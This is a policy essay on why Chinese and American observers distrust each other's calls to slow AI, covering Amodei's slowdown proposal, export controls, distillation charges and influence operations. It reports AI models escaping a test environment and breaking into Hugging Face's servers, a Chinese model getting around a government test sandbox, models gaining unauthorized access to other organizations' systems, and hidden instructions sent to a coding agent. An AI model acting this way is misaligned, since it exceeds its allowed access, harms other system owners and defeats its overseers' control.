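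American warnings are also a selective sample. Some people joined Anthropic because they already feared AI, so not all of their fear can come from what they saw there. Their warnings spread widely because they were shocking, and employees who think the risk is small have little reason to say so.

### Researchers and superintelligence

Some Chinese researchers have long taken the danger seriously. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about the possibility of superintelligence as early as 2015. Chinese academics also signed an international statement in 2023 calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. China Daily, a state newspaper, asked in an interview what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent", and Macau Post Daily reprinted the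 interview in *Superintelligence development*.

Chinese and American experts still spend their time on different subjects when they meet. The Chinese tend to raise chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans tend to raise catastrophic risks and whether future agents might deceive people or escape control. Geopolitechs bases this on its author's experience of such meetings. The participants are not a random sample of either country's scientists, and some of the Chinese participants are policymakers or work in industry.

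A subtler difference may be how far each side expects AI to advance. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several American experts long said China was not "AGI-pilled". They meant that its government and laboratories did not really believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. *Trump on superintelligence* takes the newer view that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability has good reason to worry about jobs, fraud and cyberattacks, but much less reason to worry that nobody will be able to stop it.

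Chinese researchers are working on AI that improves itself, which could lead to superintelligence. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report published in September 2026 by researchers from leading universities and technology companies, laid out five stages toward AI that improves itself without people (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it could make human oversight harder (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Westerners underestimate this work partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Americans could also underestimate Chinese worries about AI if they look only for the terms they use themselves.

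### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys show the clearest contrast between Americans and Chinese on a different question, whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. When Ipsos polled about 23,700 adults in 32 countries in 2024, 83 percent of respondents in China said they did, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

Those figures don't show how many people in either country fear losing control of AI. A person who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe can still say that today's products do more good than harm, and someone who dislikes chatbots may think talk of extinction is absurd. The survey was also online, and Ipsos warns that such samples in China are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

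When researchers asked about rules for AI instead of products, respondents favored speed less. A seven-country survey found a preference for safety over innovation, but that result is pooled across countries, so it can't show that Chinese and Americans felt equally strongly. The survey also didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected this sooner, giving it an even chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. But many of the Asian-educated researchers were not Chinese, some may have worked in America, and the question was about when AI would become powerful, not whether it would be dangerous.

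A better survey would ask the same questions of matched groups in both countries, such as engineers who train large models. It would ask how likely an AI system is to escape its operators and cause many deaths by a given date, and how much a pause would reduce that probability. As in the constructed example of two states, a government's willingness to pause depends on the reduction it expects, which none of these surveys measured.

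### Does being behind make AI look safer?

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers worry less because they are behind. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If he is right, American warnings may not persuade Chinese developers until their own models behave like the American ones, and by then both countries will be closer to the danger.

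In the spring of 2026, most estimates put Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. That lag can explain only part of the difference in views. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, they were frightened by what they expected future systems to do. Their best models at the time were far weaker than those Chinese companies had in 2026. Chinese regulators also wrote about loss of control in 2024, when their country's companies were behind.

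A follower can also learn from the leader's accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits but blocked their direct internet access. The models escaped the test environment, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyze the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

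The incident helped set off the American debate over slowing down. Zhong, writing on *Qiushi*'s website within days of OpenAI's disclosure, also treated the incident as evidence that AI could escape control, but blamed the low priority America's market-led approach gives to safety. A Chinese reader could accept this account and still think better-regulated Chinese AI was safe.

Chinese readers may also be calmer because they trust the state to contain a rogue AI system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing could respond by shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and arresting the people responsible. That might work against a system running in one Chinese data center, but it would be much less useful against one that had already copied itself to computers abroad, which is part of the scenario in China's own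 governance framework.

Solution aversion may also play a part, since a pause would keep Chinese companies in second place. It explains Xu's remark as well as inexperience does, because his remedy was for Chinese companies to catch up.

If inexperience is the main reason Chinese developers are less worried, they should become more worried as their own models misbehave, even while they remain behind. There are some early signs of this. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that the behavior of agents can be "untrustworthy". By December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But American warnings were also louder than ever that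 autumn, so Chinese developers may have been reacting to those warnings as much as to their own models.

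## Why does Beijing suspect American calls to slow AI?

Several of the Chinese critics who attacked Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 agreed that AI could be dangerous but objected to what he wanted to do about China. He proposed slowing American companies, seeking an agreement with Beijing and keeping advanced chips away from China. A reader in Beijing could easily conclude that the chip restrictions were the plan's real purpose.

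### What the essay asks for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and since about the summer this had drastically sped up progress. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents, equally out of control, could cause catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without stopping training, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

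| Aimed at | What Amodei proposed | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | Give outside evaluators the access an employee has, and agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Shrinks it |
| Both governments | Try to agree on a slower pace, with checks on compliance | Leaves it about the same if both slow equally |
| China | Sell it no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote use of data centers abroad, and act against distillation | Widens it |

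Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Export controls are the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China or giving it access to them.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. He expected Chinese projects to pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that. Export controls that widened this lead would therefore give American companies more room to slow down.

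Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. Over three years, the Americans could give up nine months of progress before China caught up. If export controls cut China's speed by a third, China would make only 24 months of progress in that time, and the Americans could give up 21 months.

Someone who sincerely wants to slow down and also fears a Chinese lead therefore has a reason to support export controls. But the extra 12 months come entirely from slowing China, and nothing would oblige the Americans to use them for safety. They could continue at full speed and be 21 months ahead at the end of the three years. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5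 years".

He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Anthropic had argued in a May policy paper that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States defended its advantage in computing power. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider American lead could make China less willing to join unless Washington offered something in return.

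### Who replied in China

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the clearest official reply when he criticized "fearmongering". Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) notes that he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. He may have meant fear of China rather than fear of AI, so his remark is weak evidence that the Chinese government thinks the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated.

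It is less clear whether the Commerce Ministry replied to the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But ABC News connected the ministry's complaints at the time to an advisory in which American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation.

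The Global Times published the harshest criticism. Its editorial said the essay's true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In four articles that week, the newspaper quoted at least eleven Chinese analysts, who largely agreed with the editorial. But the newspaper chose whom to quote, so their agreement does not amount to eleven independent confirmations.

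One of these articles also changed Amodei's meaning. He had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which ranks it above other autocracies. The article left out the word "autocratic", so he seemed to say that China led the world.

Private citizens were angry too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, that spread widely in September. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. He wrote that letting Anthropic control it would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most of the comments supported him.

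Liu's post is better evidence of what Chinese technologists think than an analyst's answer to a state newspaper, but he wasn't writing freely. He broke off one passage because he worried about the censors.

Amodei had made a similar comparison in January, saying that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Each man compared the other side's AI to a nuclear weapon in the wrong hands, and both may have been sincere.

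### The case that the appeal is a ploy

The Chinese critics did not all make the same argument, but their main points fit together:

1. China is catching up with the United States in AI.
2. The American companies that call for a slowdown keep building.
3. The same people want to keep advanced chips away from China.
4. Americans ask for limits when their lead is thin, so the appeal is really about keeping the lead.

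In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that when a leader finds it harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". China said much the same about the 1963 nuclear test ban.

### Is China catching up?

The best Chinese models nearly match the best American ones on standard tests. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between them at 2.7 percent. Stanford researchers also wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. But Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that China's best models were still several months or more behind, and that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power.

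Both can be right, since closing the last few percent on a test may take months. The lead also depends on what people measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

Under Amodei's rule, American companies with no lead could not slow down. The closer China gets, the more reason he has to want export controls, whether he cares most about safety, profit or American power, so a shrinking lead doesn't reveal his motive.

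### Do the companies keep building?

The Global Times argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief. It listed Anthropic's deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. OpenAI, which endorsed the slowdown, had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. Ma predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

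These facts are accurate enough, but a company that sincerely fears AI might act the same way. It might stop building if it trusted its rivals to stop, like a hunter in Jervis's stag hunt who would stay at his post if he trusted the others to stay. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of being sincere. He expects a sincere company to keep building 90 percent of the time while its rivals do, and an insincere one to keep building every time. When he sees Anthropic keep building, he should lower his estimate only to 47 percent. Long contracts for computing power are even weaker evidence of insincerity, because a company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train new models.

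The critics also suspected a financial motive. Amodei published the essay a day after news came out that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the company could now pass off slower revenue growth as "responsible leadership". But Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic that same week, so the share sale is not the only possible explanation for the essay's timing.

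Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, had a different theory. He said companies gain by making AI sound powerful and dangerous, because governments and investors then treat them as "strategic infrastructure". This would explain why an executive might exaggerate what AI can do, but it explains less well why he would ask for limits on it.

Liu Dian of Fudan University thought the limits themselves would help Anthropic, since established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers can. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, likewise accused the executives of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to protect their own business. The accusation applies more to costly tests than to limits on the pace of progress. If those limits applied only to the most advanced companies, less advanced ones would have a chance to catch up.

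Americans who favor regulation can share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself whether or not Amodei is sincere.

### What do export controls reveal?

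Support for export controls is the critics' best evidence, because somebody who wanted to use fear of AI to hold China back would ask for them. The controls hurt China. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing resources "the most severe problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

Before Amodei's request, Science and Technology Daily had complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic's May policy paper recommended tougher measures against China instead of dialogue. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.

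The two requests are easier to reconcile if we separate the dangers Amodei had in mind. He expected Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies were avoiding. He also thought that even if China kept control of its systems, it could use them to dominate democracies militarily. Losing control would harm both China and the United States, so they could cooperate to prevent it. Chinese military dominance would mainly harm China's rivals, so Beijing has no reason to help prevent it.

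Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming it will obey the Chinese state. This is partly unfair, because Amodei covered both possibilities, and either would be a reason to fear a Chinese lead. Shultz's stronger objection is that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Chinese regulators have described that danger since 2024.

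Bauschard also warns that a large American lead might look to Beijing like "a closing window." He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that said Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to building AI that matches humans. If that is right, export controls could provoke the conflict their supporters want to prevent.

Amodei openly stated his wish to slow China in a published essay, which his critics could quote. People trying to deceive don't usually publish their motives. But an appeal can be a ploy even when its motives are public, if its main purpose is to slow a rival. The essay gives both safety and slowing China as aims, and doesn't settle which matters more to him.

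### Do Americans seek limits when their lead is thin?

The claim that a leading country calls for restraint because its lead is thin has little historical support. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons when it proposed the Baruch Plan, and Eisenhower's science advisers expected the country to be ahead when they favored a test ban in 1958. A leader may gain from a freeze however large its lead is, but in that case a thin lead doesn't explain the timing of the American appeal to slow AI.

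Amodei's own record is ambiguous. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, before Anthropic existed and long before Chinese models were close behind. But he did not always want to slow down. He wrote in September that the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026, AI had become far more capable and had begun to misbehave in serious ways, but China had also closed much of the gap. Either the greater danger or the closer competition could explain his change of mind.

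The 2023 calls for a pause are better evidence against the Chinese argument, because the American lead was larger then. The American government's position in 2026 is also evidence against it. Trump refused to slow down, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. If the United States were using safety warnings to protect a thin lead, its leaders should have welcomed Amodei's proposal.

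The analysts in Qi's article said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse both aim to contain China. On that theory, no American position on the pace of AI could count as evidence of good faith. An offer to lift export controls in return for a joint slowdown would be a fairer test of good faith. Amodei didn't make one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

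The theory also overstates how united the Americans were. When Amodei compared chip sales to arming North Korea, he was criticizing the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Other critics of the September essay, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it would help Beijing.

### Greed, fear and conviction

Coxon is a useful witness because he had turned against his employer. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). He added that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. This is good evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, though it doesn't explain why Amodei wants export controls.

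Zhang thinks Chinese analysts often miss that explanation because they look for motives in balance sheets and opinion polls. At a conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she told a Chinese attendee that, as she understood it, Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and thinks AI may bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have the best AI. The man could hardly believe that was the whole explanation.

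ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likewise compares Anthropic's policy papers and Amodei's essays to religious dogma. If these writers are right, the Chinese analysts have mistaken conviction for greed. But that would hardly be reassuring for Beijing, because someone who sincerely believes that democracies must stay ahead will go on trying to keep China behind even when stopping would be more profitable.

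Amodei's fear of AI may be just as sincere. His plan would slow Anthropic's own progress and let outsiders report its failures. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in November it delayed training its next model.

Outsiders still can't tell whether he would have asked for a slowdown if Anthropic had been in third place, or whether he would give up export controls if China agreed to slow down and let others check. A Chinese negotiator could find out the second by making the offer.

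### The terms for cooperation

Some of the Chinese scholars who rejected Amodei's plan wanted cooperation on other terms. Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said that AI governance must not lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries' development. He also worried that rivalry would leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards (quoted in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

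The same Global Times article treated the American companies' disclosures about the danger as true, though it rejected the remedy that one of them proposed. It described four cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It argued that winning the race would not make such risks disappear.

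Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, objected that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors. This is a complaint about trade, and the two governments could bargain over it even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Liu Shaoshan doubted the companies' motives but said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

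Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's answer would be that both sides slow down, with checks. But if China accepted this, it would be agreeing to stay behind, with fewer chips, and to let in inspectors it might suspect of spying.

Lifting export controls is an obvious thing to offer China in exchange for its cooperation, but it would take away the protection Amodei wants in case China doesn't keep its word. In the earlier example, American companies could then safely give up only nine months of progress instead of 21. They wouldn't need that protection if China really slowed down too, so the dispute is partly about who moves first, as it was between Baruch and Gromyko in 1946.

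Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten to hold back China's progress unless it agrees to a mutual slowdown. The deterrence model supports such a threat if Beijing is simply trying to overtake the United States. But if Chinese leaders already believe that American talk of safety is a cover for containment, the threat would confirm that belief.

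Export controls still leave room for some cooperation. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which did not require either country to slow down or give up chips.

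## Why do Americans suspect Chinese and domestic calls for AI restraint?

Americans who distrust calls for AI restraint make three accusations. Some think China's proposals for governing AI are attempts to gain influence or chips. Some expect China to sign a safety agreement and then break it. Others think Americans who want to slow AI down are serving China, whether or not they know it.

### Influence, delay or safety

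In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The plan called for common standards, safety testing, open-source models and help for poorer countries, but set no limit on how capable AI could become. Li complained about a shortage of chips and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

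The Trump administration had published its own AI plan three days earlier. The administration wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards there for facial recognition and surveillance. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". China supported the scientific panel and the regular dialogue on AI that the UN had just set up.

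China almost certainly wanted influence. An organization in Shanghai would help it set the agenda, and offers of help would win it friends among poorer countries. But a government can want both influence and safety, and the United States also chose its partners when it left China out of the 2024 meeting of AI safety institutes. The plan doesn't fit well with the suspicion that China wanted to slow American companies down, because nothing in it would have done so. It would also have required little sacrifice from Chinese developers, so it is weak evidence that Beijing feared losing control of AI.

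Some Americans also distrust China when it offers AI freely. In 2026, the House Select Committee on China published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. A cheap Chinese model may well create dependence. But an official who treats both Chinese openness and Chinese calls for restraint as ploys sees China much as Dulles saw the Soviet Union, and no Chinese policy could improve that view.

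### Trading chips for safety

In May 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover ways to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". The news site Domino Theory reported that American experts immediately disagreed about whether the talks required tighter or looser export controls.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls. He thinks a larger lead would give Washington time to write the rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them. Bessent also thought the lead mattered, and doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was.

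Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire also works, would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and argued that Americans should be open to compromising on them because they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, doubted that safety talks could survive tighter controls. He had argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that worldwide safety rules can't work without China, and that American efforts to hold China back were blocking such rules.

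One difficulty with Mallaby's argument is that if the controls barely slow China down, lifting them would do the United States little harm, but China might not give much in return. A trade works best if the chips would benefit China more than letting China have them would harm American security. That is possible, since Chinese companies want chips for serving ordinary customers as well as for training frontier models.

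McGuire may be right that China wants concessions, but China could want them whether or not it also fears AI. As in the constructed example of states A and B, a government that expects concessions has a reason to hide its fear. Chips are also riskier to offer than money, because a country that breaks the agreement can use them to race. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in batches and checking compliance before each one. If there were ten batches and China cheated right after the first, it would get only that one.

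The Trump administration has already given up some of what it could have offered China in negotiations. In January 2026, it approved limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's most powerful chips. When the two governments announced their dialogue four months later, Washington could use those sales to get a safety promise only by threatening to stop them. It had not agreed to sell more advanced chips, such as the B30A.

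### Would China sign and then cheat?

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on a large scale. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they wrote that the six Chinese companies had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge.

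The agencies said Chinese companies took care to avoid detection. The companies bought access through middlemen called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and spread requests over many providers so that no single provider would notice. When one route failed, software switched to another. MiniMax also sent Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, hidden instructions meant to make it operate as if it were a MiniMax product.

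The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the American models they listed, until September 2025, months after the first version of R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain the discrepancy, and a dating error wouldn't refute the main charge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

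China accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News. The accusation concerns American motives, and it could be true even if the companies did everything the agencies described.

The accusation is weaker evidence about whether China would keep safety promises than it first appears. The companies broke American firms' terms of use, but that is different from the Chinese government breaking an agreement it had signed. The agencies themselves called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" in AI research. A government would also endanger itself by secretly building an uncontrollable AI, whereas copying a rival's model mainly harms the rival.

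The risk of losing control of AI would deter the Chinese government from cheating only if the government believed in it, so Americans who think Beijing underestimates that risk have more reason to expect cheating. The accusation of copying also matters if a treaty would rely on Beijing to police its own companies. If officials knew about the copying, they let it continue when it helped Chinese industry, even though they enforce censorship rules on the same companies.

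An agreement between the governments themselves is a better precedent. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither country would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye found the next year that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. In 2018, a senior National Security Agency official, Rob Joyce, said China was violating it. China may have kept the promise for a time, or it may have cut back for other reasons and then resumed, but the promise alone wasn't enough to stop the hacking.

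The distillation charge also weakens the American argument that China would race ahead if American companies paused. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader, but not pass it. Suppose Chinese companies are nine months behind and owe half their speed to copying. If the Americans stopped for 15 months, the Chinese companies would catch up after nine, then move at half speed for the other six. They would still take the lead, but by three months instead of the six that a rival doing all its own research would gain.

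### What Trump said in September

On September 14, two days after Amodei published his essay, Trump attacked him in a series of social media posts. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a perfect little angel" and called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and said China would benefit most from a slowdown.

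Whether an American slowdown would help China depends largely on whether China slows down too, and Amodei had proposed seeking an agreement with Beijing. Whether AI could escape control is a separate question that doesn't depend on China at all. Trump also wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right about how powerful AI will become, an AI that nobody could control would be very dangerous, although he may expect people to keep control of it.

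The people accused of conspiring want different things. Many opponents of data centers worry about electricity bills, land or water. Amodei worries about people losing control of AI, and a successful campaign against data centers would hurt his company, which depends on them.

Trump was also defending an unpopular position before the November elections. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) cited an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 61 percent of Americans, and 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. Two of his allies, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Mike Rogers in Michigan, supported efforts to pause data center construction in their states. Trump nevertheless called the backlash a Democratic hoax, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. Blaming a hidden enemy is convenient for a politician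 whose own voters disagree with him, but other Americans had been looking for a Chinese campaign for months.

### The search for Chinese backing

In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality, was investing in Stratos, a planned data center in Utah about twice the size of Manhattan. He claimed that two local organizations opposing it were working for the Chinese government.

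Both groups denied the accusation. O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but tax records for one of the groups, Alliance for a Better Utah, show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

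Republicans in Congress took up the broader claim in June, when members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese influence was partly fueling opposition to data centers (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). The committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. In its letter, it cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). That figure covers opposition of every kind, so it doesn't show how much China contributed.

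Investigators did find Chinese influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. The first group posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and fake accounts connected to it falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

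In late August, the social media company X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched for an unusual hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots and found 90 of the posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts that nobody had responded to. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views.

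| Claim | What supports it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts blamed data centers for electricity bills | OpenAI traced ChatGPT accounts to probable Chinese operators | No meaningful spread beyond the operation |
| Fake accounts attacked American technology policy and OpenAI | OpenAI linked ChatGPT users to a network of accounts on X | Little or no response, and no spread beyond X |
| A Chinese bot farm joined the data center debate | X identified 200 accounts, and Linvill found 90 posts | Almost no audience |
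| China paid two groups in Utah | O'Leary's statements, which he later withdrew | None shown |

The first and third rows may describe the same operation. Linvill's hashtag, *capacityauction*, also appears in OpenAI's report, and both sets of posts linked to news about the same kind of electricity auction. Therefore, X's announcement shouldn't count as a fully independent second discovery.

OpenAI and X also have interests in the dispute. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has tried to raise money for data centers, and X's owner, Elon Musk, has an AI business that depends on them. Both companies would benefit if Americans came to see their opponents as tools of China. Their claim to have found Chinese operators therefore calls for some caution, but OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is more convincing because it went against the company's interest.

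Even on generous assumptions, the posts had a tiny effect. If each of the 90 posts had persuaded 1,000 people, that would have been about 0.03 percent of American adults. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) compares two polls by the news organization Heatmap. Voters were evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025, but 71 percent were opposed in May 2026, a rise in opposition of at least 20 percentage points.

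### Money for activist groups

In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged Chinese campaign, funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, against data centers (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). Singham told The New York Times in 2023 that he took no orders from any government or political party. In September, two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to look into tax-exempt groups (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

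The more serious evidence concerns the funding of activist groups. Masley, who thinks China's effect on the backlash has been negligible, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some American groups, and that these groups helped to block data centers in one or two places. Many angry residents also took part, so the projects might have failed anyway. A donor who sympathizes with China may also act without instructions from Beijing.

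One way to judge groups that call for AI restraint is to check whether they apply the same standard to the United States and China. *Activist network wants you scared of AI* (Crozier 2026), published by the Washington Examiner, accuses a network of left-wing groups of wanting Americans to fear AI "unless China's using it". If a group condemns American military AI but excuses the Chinese equivalent, it probably cares about something besides the danger. Many AI safety advocates, including Amodei, pass this test because they worry about Chinese AI too.

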